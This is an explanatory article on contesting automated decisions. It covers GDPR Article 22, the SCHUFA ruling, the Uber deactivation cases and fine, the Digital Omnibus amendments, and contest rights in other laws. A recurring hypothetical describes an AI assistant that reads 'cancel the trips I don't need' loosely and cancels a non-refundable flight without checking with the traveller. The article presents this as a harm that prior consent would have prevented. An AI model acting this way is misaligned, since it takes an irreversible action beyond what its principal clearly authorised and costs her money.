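# Contesting automated decisions: legal rights, system design, appeals and prior consent

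## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action on a person's behalf, that software takes or effectively determines. Banks use software to refuse loans, public agencies use it to cut benefits, and online platforms use it to remove posts and close accounts. To contest such a decision is to argue that it was wrong or unjustified and ask for a different one. Contestability is how far a system and the organisation using it let people do this effectively. People have a legal right to contest in some places, but elsewhere they depend on whatever the organisation chooses to offer.

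Suppose fraud-detection software flags a ride-hailing driver's trips and shuts his account, and his income stops. He thinks the software has made a mistake and wants the account back. Or suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant to "cancel the trips I don't need". The assistant goes through her bookings, wrongly classes a flight to a conference as one of them, and cancels the non-refundable ticket.

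The driver and the traveller are both decision subjects, the people whom an automated decision affects. The driver faces a company that has decided something about him and may have reasons to stand by it. The traveller is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and nobody decided anything against her. Her complaint is about the assistant's interpretation, the reading of her six words on which it acted. The company can reopen the driver's account, but the traveller's money may be gone even if her complaint is upheld.

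### Explanation, recourse, objection and feedback

Contesting an automated decision overlaps with several other ways of responding to it, and a refused loan is the usual example for telling them apart. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that the bank's software turned her down for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". This is an explanation, an account of how or why the software reached its decision. Even if it is clear, it doesn't let her check that the bank had her figures right, test whether other figures would have changed the result, or compare herself with applicants the bank accepted. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, but to contest the decision she has to be able to direct the inquiry herself.

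If she accepts that the refusal was right, she might ask what to change, for example by paying off a credit card or requesting a smaller loan. This is recourse, which means what a person could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. If she instead believes that she would have repaid the loan and that the bank misjudged her, she is contesting the decision, because she wants the existing one corrected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) bases its whole account on this contrast.

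Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contesting a decision also changes the relationship between the two sides. Recourse is cooperative, because the applicant trusts the decision and takes the advice. A person who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may have little wish to help her find it. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage to Aisha, a first-time buyer, because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date or miscalculated. Recourse would mean paying down debt that she does not have.

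"Wrong" needs some care here, because a decision can be wrong in more than one way. Freiesleben and colleagues give formal definitions. Write y = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and y = 0 if she would not. Write p(x) for the true probability of repayment among people with her features x (income, debts and so on), and τ for the threshold above which the bank lends. Then:

- a decision is normatively correct if it matches y, so that the bank lends to exactly those who would repay;
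- a decision is epistemically correct if the bank lends when p(x) > τ and refuses otherwise;
- the actual decision uses the model's estimate of the probability and the features as the bank has recorded them, and either may be off.

If the threshold is 0.90 and Aisha's true figures warrant 0.93, but an outdated record lowers the estimate to 0.85, the refusal is epistemically wrong because the bank has broken its own rule. If her true figures warrant only 0.85 but she would in fact have repaid, the bank has followed its rule and still misjudged her. She might also challenge the rule itself, by arguing that the threshold is too strict or that fair-lending principles should override it. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the rule, reasoning that most disagreements never reach a court and that an organisation is more likely to give way when a person holds it to its own standards.

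The right to object in data-protection law applies to the use of personal data rather than to a decision made with it, though it is easily mistaken for a right to contest. Under Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a person can in certain circumstances tell an organisation to stop using their personal data. If the driver objects and wins, the company stops running his trip records through its fraud software, but his account may stay shut.

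Feedback is weaker still. If the traveller clicks a thumbs-down button, the developer may use the click to improve the assistant, but nobody owes her a reply or a ticket. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 real disputes over AI systems, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) use "contestation" only for explicit demands on identifiable people or institutions. They distinguish it from both feedback and resistance, where people work around a system. A driver who learns which trip patterns trigger the fraud software and avoids them has improved his position without asking the company for anything.

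### The stages of a challenge

In the essay *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) divides an idealised challenge into six stages, and the needs of the person making the challenge change from one stage to the next.

1. Harm discovery. The system produces a harmful decision and the person learns of it. The driver finds out when he cannot log in, but someone whom software has quietly ranked lower may never know. The need here is notice. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for US government systems, want the notice to disclose that software played a part, and to let people understand how the decision came about and what they must present to contest it.

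2. System explanation. The person asks why. The driver needs particulars: he cannot rebut "suspicious activity", but he can rebut a claim about three trips on a given night.

3. Challenge consideration. The person decides whether a challenge is worth making, using the explanation and anything else available, such as audits or documentation. He needs some way to check the claims, and some reason to think that anyone will answer. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social-media users about content moderation, and 245 had chosen not to appeal. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, recount, some did not know how to, and others expected no response.

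4. Challenge argument. The person argues for a different decision, on the basis of their own information. This takes a channel that works and a reviewer who will look at facts the software never considered. Landau and colleagues give the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity": the factors in the software should not be the only way to prove it.

5. AI system argument. The system may answer with a justification, which differs from an explanation. In Diakopoulos's loan example the explanation is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was above a threshold. The justification is that lending above the threshold would violate the bank's responsible-lending policy and expose her to unaffordable debt. She can dispute the explanation on the facts and the justification on principle, provided that she gets to see both and to reply. In practice the company, more than its software,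 will usually be making this argument.

6. Resolution. Someone decides whether the decision stands. The driver needs human review, which means reconsideration by a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. He also needs known criteria for success, and a remedy that someone actually carries out.

An appeal is the formal procedure for contesting a decision, and it mostly occupies the last three stages. A challenge can fail well before then. Stewart lists five kinds of failure: no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without a remedy. The last occurs, for example, when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. In Stewart's view, research and regulation have concentrated on missing reasons, but the challenge of a person who gets reasons may still fail in any of the other four ways.

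Diakopoulos acknowledges that real disputes are messier than the six stages, because the stages assume that a person can make the other side respond. In the cases that Pi and colleagues collected, institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of complaint, defended the algorithm, withheld information, or made small concessions and delayed. Successes were often partial or reversible. These cases show how a determined organisation can resist at every stage, but Pi and colleagues picked well-documented, high-impact disputes, so we can infer little about how often ordinary appeals meet such treatment.

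The traveller's case doesn't fit the sequence neatly. She may discover the harm only at the airport, and it is unclear whether she should argue with the assistant, its developer, or the airline, which followed its instructions exactly.

### Where the idea comes from

The requirement of notice and a hearing long predates machine learning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that people whose rights a government decision affects must receive notice and a chance to be heard, at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the probable value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost.

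Landau and colleagues discuss these rulings alongside the arrival of large computers in banks and government offices in the 1960s. Congress responded to the computers with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave consumers access to their credit reports and rights over them, and later with the Privacy Act, which let people see the records federal agencies held on them.

Constitutional due process binds governments, so it does not protect a driver whom a private company has shut out. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and adapted to digital systems.

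European law reached private companies earlier, through data protection law. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allowed exceptions, for instance where the person had a chance to give their point of view. Its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, expressly gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human takes a meaningful part. People can exercise this right against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for the decision.

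Designers took up the subject later. In *Designing contestability* (2017), Hirsch and colleagues worked on software that scores how well psychotherapists conduct their sessions. They worried that managers would use the scores as a blunt assessment tool, and they wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record disagreement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) summarises their proposals as testing the model for accuracy, making its output traceable, training its users and continuing to monitor it. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada applied the idea to data-protection law as "contestability by design", arguing that the means of contesting should be a requirement at each stage of a system's life.

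### A narrow and a broad meaning

Hirsch's therapists could challenge the software while using it, whereas the driver can only challenge a decision after it has been made. Writers still disagree about which of these situations "contestability" should cover.

Huang and Grote defend a narrow definition of contestability, under which a decision is contestable when the person it affects gets information that can support a demand to revoke it. They count review, correction and reruns as forms of revoking. The definition covers only past decisions about an individual layperson. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not be enough on its own to overturn the decision.

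Huang and Grote's definition doesn't cover whether anyone should be using the model at all. They treat that as a separate question of justification, for experts and institutions to answer about the whole population. For simplicity, they also set aside cases where a human makes the final decision on a model's advice. This is a large exclusion because many organisations work this way.

Under the broad definition, contestability means openness to human intervention throughout a system's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after launch. Almada's proposal and the later design framework by Alfrink and colleagues both fit this definition. It covers questions that the driver could never raise in his own appeal, such as whether the fraud software should exist or whether it flags one group of drivers more than another. It also includes a role for operators, auditors and groups of affected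 people.

Its weakness is that a company could consult drivers during development, audit its model every year, and still give this driver no way to recover his account. Huang and Grote raise a similar practical objection. The information that justifies a model for a population may be quite different from what one person needs to fight one decision, and using one word for both makes it harder to work out what to provide.

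Much of the disagreement goes away if contesting means only the act of disputing a decision, and contestability means the property that makes the act effective. Whether a person has any chance of success depends on choices the company made long before the dispute, such as whether it kept a record of the inputs. Someone judging a procedure therefore has to look at the whole life of the system and ask whether any of it helped the person who complained.

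### Why allow it, and what each reason requires

Lyons and colleagues read 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed contestability as one of its principles. They found no agreement on whether it was valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. Kaminski's *Binary Governance* sorts the concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms into dignity, the legitimacy of the reasoning, and practical consequences such as error and bias, and concludes that no single regulatory approach can deal with all of them. Similarly, a procedure designed to serve one of the usual reasons for contestability (accuracy, dignity and holding power to account) may not serve the others.

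If the aim is accuracy, the best procedure may involve very little argument. Huang and Grote suggest that a bank could catch errors like Aisha's by confirming its records with applicants and rerunning the software. In one of the Australian submissions, National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias and that the new decision can be hard to reproduce. Appeals do help expose faults, and Landau and colleagues want agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system. But people with little money or time contest decisions less often, and one person can rarely see a pattern of discrimination from a single case. Accuracy therefore also requires audits and figures such as the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse.

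Rerunning an automated decision without communicating with the person affected would do little for their dignity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, according to which people accept decisions when they have a voice, are treated neutrally and with respect, and receive explanations they can understand. On this view, a hearing is worth having even if the decision stands. The danger is that the procedure will be courteous but never change any decision. The paper also warns that appeals without clear access and support lead the public to see process as "a performance".

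Holding a company to account takes more than courteous treatment, because the company controls the data and the software and makes the final decision unless someone removes that power. Several Australian submissions therefore asked for a legally enforceable right, limits on trade secrecy, reviewers from outside the organisation and the possibility of group claims. These demands are hard to reconcile with a quick remedy. The company that shut the driver's account can reopen it faster than any tribunal could order it to, but its own staff would be judging their employer's decision.

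The traveller's main interest is control over her own affairs. Prior consent is agreement obtained from a person before a decision or action takes effect. Seeking it might have protected her interest, and would have required asking her only one question about one flight.

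## Which automated decisions can be contested under the GDPR

In the European Union, a driver who wants his account back looks first to Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers fewer decisions than its reputation suggests, and the easiest way to see which ones is to take its tests in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Did software take it without meaningful human involvement?
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or effects of similar weight?
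4. If so, does one of three exceptions permit it? The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or EU or national law must authorise it, or the person must have explicitly consented.
5. Which safeguards does the organisation then owe?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 does not apply, so it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. The person can still demand a copy of their data, the correction of errors in it and sometimes an end to its use. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the decision is unlawful.

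### When a score is itself the decision

Closing an account is plainly a decision. Credit is harder to classify, because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. It predicts each person's behaviour from that of a group with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had decided nothing about her, because it only supplied the score and lenders made the decisions.

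OQ complained to the data-protection authority in Hesse, which declined to act, and she took the authority to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in December 2023 (*SCHUFA*, C-634/21). It held that an agency takes an automated decision when it calculates such a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

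The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded that the agency explain the logic behind her score, because the agency would not have made a decision. The lender would have owed her an explanation, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The Court of Justice didn't set a percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads to the refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score falls below a certain line, while another refuses 60 of them, after a loan officer has looked at their payslips and savings. The first bank draws strongly on the score and the second probably doesn't, so the same score from the same agency could count as a decision at the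 first bank but only as information at the second. To find out which kind of bank she is dealing with, an applicant would need the bank's refusal figures, or a regulator that has them.

The ruling also leaves agencies with few exceptions to rely on. OQ had no contract with SCHUFA and had not applied to it for a loan. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough. Otherwise the agency needs the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. Germany had a statute on credit scores, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether that statute met the GDPR's conditions.

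Strictly, the judgment covers only credit agencies, but its reasoning seems to apply to any supplier whose scores other people follow, such as a company that rates prospective tenants or ranks job applicants.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person click to approve a decision. Human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

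The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to ride-hailing in three judgments of 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola. One of the Uber cases concerned drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only raised the suspicion, and that employees in a specialised risk team then investigated and made the decision. The district court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated.

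In effect, the company had to prove that its reviewers exercised judgement. An organisation chart with a risk team on it would be much weaker evidence of this than records of what the reviewer had on screen, how long a case took, whether the file included the driver's account, and how often reviewers rejected a flag. A team that approves every flag will struggle to show that it exercised judgement, even if its software is excellent.

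In the other two cases, the court looked at routine management by software, including ride allocation, fare setting, Ola's fraud-probability scores and its automatic deductions from drivers' pay. It treated several of these as automated decisions too. Article 22 can therefore cover small, repeated decisions that together determine someone's income, as well as a single major decision like dismissal.

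Under this test, if a well-trained employee weighs the evidence before closing the driver's account, the decision falls outside Article 22 and the driver loses the express right to contest it. He has less to rely on if the employee was wrong, even though the first decision may have been fairer. *SCHUFA* narrows this gap a little, because a bank employee who nearly always follows the score does not stop the score from being a decision. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that covers some decisions people make with the help of software.

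### Legal and similarly significant effects

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. The 2018 guidelines give the cancellation of a contract, the refusal of a housing benefit and the denial of citizenship as examples. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. According to the guidelines, the decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at its most extreme, to exclude or discriminate against people. Decisions about credit, jobs, healthcare and education are the usual examples. The preamble to the GDPR mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect.

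People disagree about whether Article 22 covers short suspensions. The article sets no minimum duration, though a month's suspension may leave a driver who relies on one app unable to pay his rent, while an hour's is only an annoyance. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court thought that a temporary block had no lasting effect on a driver and therefore fell outside the article. Companies that suspend drivers before investigating depend on that argument.

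Article 22 does not clearly cover the traveller whose assistant cancelled her flight. The cancellation had a legal effect in the sense that it ended a contract. But Article 22 presupposes that a controller decides something about a person, and the assistant's developer would say that the traveller made the decision herself and the assistant carried out her request.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

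Article 22(1) gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this prohibits organisations from making such decisions unless an exception applies, or allows them to do so until the person objects.

The case for the second reading rested mostly on the text. The article is worded as a right, and it sits in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, in a section that begins with the right to object. The EU's directive on data protection in policing, adopted alongside the GDPR, requires member states to make comparable decisions "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. Legislators presumably had a reason to leave that word out of the GDPR article.

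The 2018 guidelines nevertheless interpreted Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything. One argument for this reading is that the safeguards give people a right to human intervention in the cases that the exceptions permit, which would be strange if they could already stop any automated decision by objecting. Another is that people often don't know that software made the decision, so they can't object to it.

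The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which can be infringed even if nobody invokes it. An organisation must therefore identify which exception applies before it starts using the software. A regulator can also act on a decision when nobody affected has complained.

### The exceptions and the right to contest

The express right to contest is in Article 22(3), and it belongs to only two of the three exceptions.

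| Exception | What the organisation must show | Where the right to contest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | Article 22(3) |
| Consent | The person explicitly agreed to an automated decision | Article 22(3) |
| Authorisation by law | EU or national law permits the decision and contains suitable safeguards | The authorising law |

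When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, it must at least provide human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble adds an explanation of the decision to this list. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice based a right to an explanation on the separate rules on access to data.

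Article 22 sets out little procedure. Under the GDPR's general rules, an organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, with up to two more months if the case is complex. If it does not act on the request, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain or sue. But Article 22 gives the reviewer no standard for judging the decision and does not require the reviewer to be independent. Of the failures Stewart lists, it does least to prevent a forum without standards.

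Where a law authorises an automated decision, the person has to look in that law for any right to contest it. This exception matters most for public bodies, which decide taxes and benefits under statute. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR, for example, permits some automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, provided they aren't based on profiling. A private organisation relying on this permission meets the safeguard requirement if it offers human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision. Dutch public bodies are subject to ordinary administrative law, which has its own objection and appeal procedures. France lets its administration make some decisions by algorithm alone, but not decisions on administrative appeals.

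When software cuts a person's benefit under a statute, that person may well have a right to contest the decision, though not under Article 22(3). That right is sometimes better than a bank customer's, with deadlines and eventual review by a judge. In *SCHUFA* the Court used the preamble as a guide to what suitable safeguards include. The preamble lists human intervention and a right to challenge the decision, so a national law that offered neither would be hard to defend.

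Article 22(4) further restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may make these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it must have suitable safeguards in either case.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for breaking these rules. The case concerned drivers in much the same position as the one whose account the fraud software closed. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data-protection authority, traces the case to a collective complaint that La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its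 main European establishment in the Netherlands. The complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for transferring data out of the EU.

The decision is dated 17 August, and the authority published it on 21 August, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. It covers two kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Two of the triggers, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, were unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver had supposedly accepted without meaning to complete them. The systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority found that no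 human had taken part in these decisions, as CNIL reports, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing from the platform.

Uber told Sterling that it strongly disagreed and would appeal. It made several points, and they bear on different parts of Article 22.

The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which is an argument about whether their effects were significant. The Amsterdam district court accepted a similar argument in 2021. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, described the effect differently: "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." Much will depend on how long the suspensions actually lasted, because some may not have been brief even if most were.

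Uber also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, and said that it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review. The denial contradicts the authority's findings on low ratings, so the court hearing the appeal will have to establish what happened. If Uber shows that employees were involved, the court will presumably then ask what they did, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked in 2023.

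The spokesperson added that Uber's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. But under *SCHUFA*, an automated decision is allowed only if an exception applies. A company that relies on contract or consent must also give people a way to dispute the decision afterwards, and doing so can't replace the contract or consent.

Finally, Uber called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it can't be compared directly with the €825 million fine. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, which explains its size better than the number of drivers affected. The only larger GDPR fine was the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce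 or reverse headline fines after years of appeals.

Ravia and Hammer (2026) write in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that Uber has since stopped the violations. The fine does not compensate drivers for lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, six years after the original complaint. Enforcement this slow does very little for a driver who needs his account back this week, though a company's fear of a similar fine may help him.

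### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators were already debating changes to Article 22 while the Dutch authority was finishing the Uber case. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a rule that software alone may take a significant decision only in the three permitted cases. It would also widen the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

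The first change, from "prohibited unless" to "permitted only if", matters even though the two phrases logically cover exactly the same decisions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court of Justice had based its *SCHUFA* ruling on the existing wording. Under the Commission's wording, a company could argue that automation was now an ordinary option with conditions attached, and that the older case law no longer applied.

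The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a critical joint opinion in February 2026. They objected most prominently to a narrower definition of personal data, which White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That definition also matters for Article 22, because the GDPR applies only to personal data.

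The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, changed its text on Article 22 several times. The first compromise was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed it, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the changes to the structure of Article 22 among those that appeared to have been dropped. By April the text again included an amended Article 22. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the government chairing the talks, says that several delegations had asked for a text that kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and the person's right. The note leaves the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR and moves the clarification about contracts into recital 38, part of the preamble. The May version restated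 the right in the recital as well, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a full draft of its negotiating mandate, followed on 22 June. It restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and puts the exceptions in the same paragraph. The right to contest moves up to paragraph 2. It still applies to decisions based on contract or consent, along with the rights to obtain human intervention and express a point of view. Recital 38 includes the Commission's idea that, for contracts, the controller is not prevented from leaving a decision to software just because a human could also take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

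Governments were not ready to approve the June draft. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that they took it off the agenda and left it to Ireland, which took over the chair in July. The Council of the EU agreed its mandate on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations on the draft continued for four months after June, so anyone relying on the June wording of Article 22 should check it against the October text.

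Parliament had still not agreed its own position on 25 October, when Rijo (2026) wrote *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, although two of its committees had a draft report by the summer. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, and the three institutions cannot begin negotiating a final text until Parliament has one. In March, heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. Article 22 applies as it stands until a new text takes effect.

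### What "necessary for a contract" would permit

The clarification addresses a real doubt. Suppose Aisha applies for her mortgage online and the bank's software refuses her within seconds. The bank needs to decide whether she can repay before it can lend, but it is less clear that the decision needs to be automated. Banks assessed borrowers by hand for a long time, and under the 2018 guidelines automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. The guidelines' example of a case where it might be necessary is a job advertisement that draws tens of thousands of applications. An employer with 80 applicants would find it much harder to argue that automation is necessary, and perhaps so would a bank with enough loan officers.

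The Court of Justice has also been strict about a similar phrase elsewhere in the GDPR. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises. If that reasoning carries over to Article 22, speed and lower cost won't make automation necessary. A bank can reply that the exception, read literally, requires only the *decision* to be necessary, not the method of making it. Both readings are defensible, so cautious banks either ask for consent or involve an employee in the decision.

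Under the clarification, it would no longer matter that a person could make the bank's decision. The bank could refuse Aisha automatically as long as the credit assessment itself was necessary for the loan. The employer with 80 applicants could let software reject most of them, if choosing among applicants is a necessary step towards an employment contract. A ride-hailing company might argue that suspending drivers suspected of fraud is necessary to perform its contract with drivers, and it would not have to explain why employees couldn't make the decision. It would still have to show that the suspension was necessary and provide the safeguards.

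The effect of this wording depends on whether it ends up in the article or in a recital. The Commission proposed putting it in the article, where it would bind the courts. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the operative text, so a court could still interpret necessity fairly strictly. I expect most judges would follow the recital, since it doesn't contradict the article, but a company that relied on it to automate decisions would be taking some risk.

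Another amendment could make it harder for people to gather evidence for a challenge. Drivers have often used access requests to find out what a platform's software recorded about them. The Commission proposed that an organisation could refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might make that claim about any driver who wants his trip records to fight a suspension. The Council of the EU's June draft is narrower and requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

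A wider contract exception would mean that more people receive decisions no human has looked at, but it could also strengthen some people's right to contest them. A bank that now has an employee glance at each refusal, in the hope of staying outside Article 22, could instead rely openly on the contract exception. Aisha would then have an express right to make someone at the bank look at her figures, which she does not clearly have while the bank insists that someone already has.

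## How other laws write a right to contest or to human review

Aisha's position is uncertain because of the GDPR's wording, and other legislatures have worded their laws differently. Kaminski and Urban offer a way to classify the options and argue that the law should include an individual right.

Kaminski and Urban were writing in 2021, when most American proposals for regulating AI relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, which did little for a person who wanted one decision changed. They want an individual right in addition to these measures. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's fraud software is right about 98 of every 100 drivers it flags, and equally accurate for every group of drivers. The software may well pass the audit, but two of every 100 flagged drivers are honest and still locked out, and the audit neither identifies them nor gives them a chance to respond.

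Kaminski and Urban sort contest rights along two axes. One is how far the law fixes the procedure. A contestation rule spells out the steps and deadlines, while a contestation standard requires some suitable way to contest and leaves the organisation to design it. The other is whether the law provides only a procedure or also a substantive right, meaning a test that tells the person when they are entitled to win. Four existing procedures illustrate the combinations:

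| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | US copyright takedowns | US credit-card billing disputes |
| **Standard** | GDPR right to contest | EU "right to be forgotten" |

When a platform takes down a video after a copyright complaint, the uploader can send a counter-notice. The platform must then generally restore the video within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues. The law sets out precise steps but never requires the platform to decide who is right. The Fair Credit Billing Act gives cardholders who dispute a charge both a procedure and a standard. It sets deadlines for the card issuer, stops it from collecting the disputed sum in the meantime, and defines what counts as a billing error. The right to be forgotten defines when a person can have data erased or a search result removed, but leaves much of the procedure to the company.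 Article 22 provides neither detailed steps nor a standard for deciding whether a challenge succeeds.

A company can satisfy a rule by following the required steps without much thought, but a regulator can tell whether it followed them. A standard lets the company adapt the procedure to the case, but also lets it design a procedure that serves its own interests.

### The laws side by side

The table shows how eight laws handle these choices, as of 5 December 2026.

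| Law and status | What triggers the right | Are partly automated decisions covered? | Must a human review? | Deadline | If the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86. Start date open to dispute; safely usable from 2 December 2027 | A decision based on a listed high-risk AI system, with serious effects | Yes | No, explanation only | None stated | Nothing stated |
| EU Platform Work Directive. National laws due by 2 December 2026 | A decision about a platform worker that software takes or supports | Yes | Yes, and a human must take any decision to close an account | Two weeks | Correct the decision or pay compensation |
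| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These rules in force since 5 February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No | Yes, on request | Generally one month | Nothing stated |
| Brazil's data-protection law, Article 20. In force since 2020 | An automated decision that affects the person's interests | No | No | None in the article | Nothing stated |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1. In force since September 2023 | Any exclusively automated decision using personal information | No | An employee able to review the decision must hear the person | None in the section | Correct the data; nothing stated about the decision |
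| Colorado SB 26-189. Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 | An adverse outcome in a listed field that software materially influenced | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable | None in the act; 45 days in the August draft rules | Reconsider the decision |
| California SB 947. Operative from 1 July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Yes | Yes, before the decision | Notice when the employee learns of the decision | Employer may not use an output it can't corroborate |
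| US Fair Credit Reporting Act. In force since 1971 | A disputed item in a credit file | The right concerns data, however the decision was made | No | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Correct or delete the item |

### An explanation without a review

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it applies even when an employee made the final choice. The listed uses include credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers and deciding on public benefits. The person affected can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it is most useful to someone in Aisha's position, who may fall outside Article 22 because an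 employee was involved.

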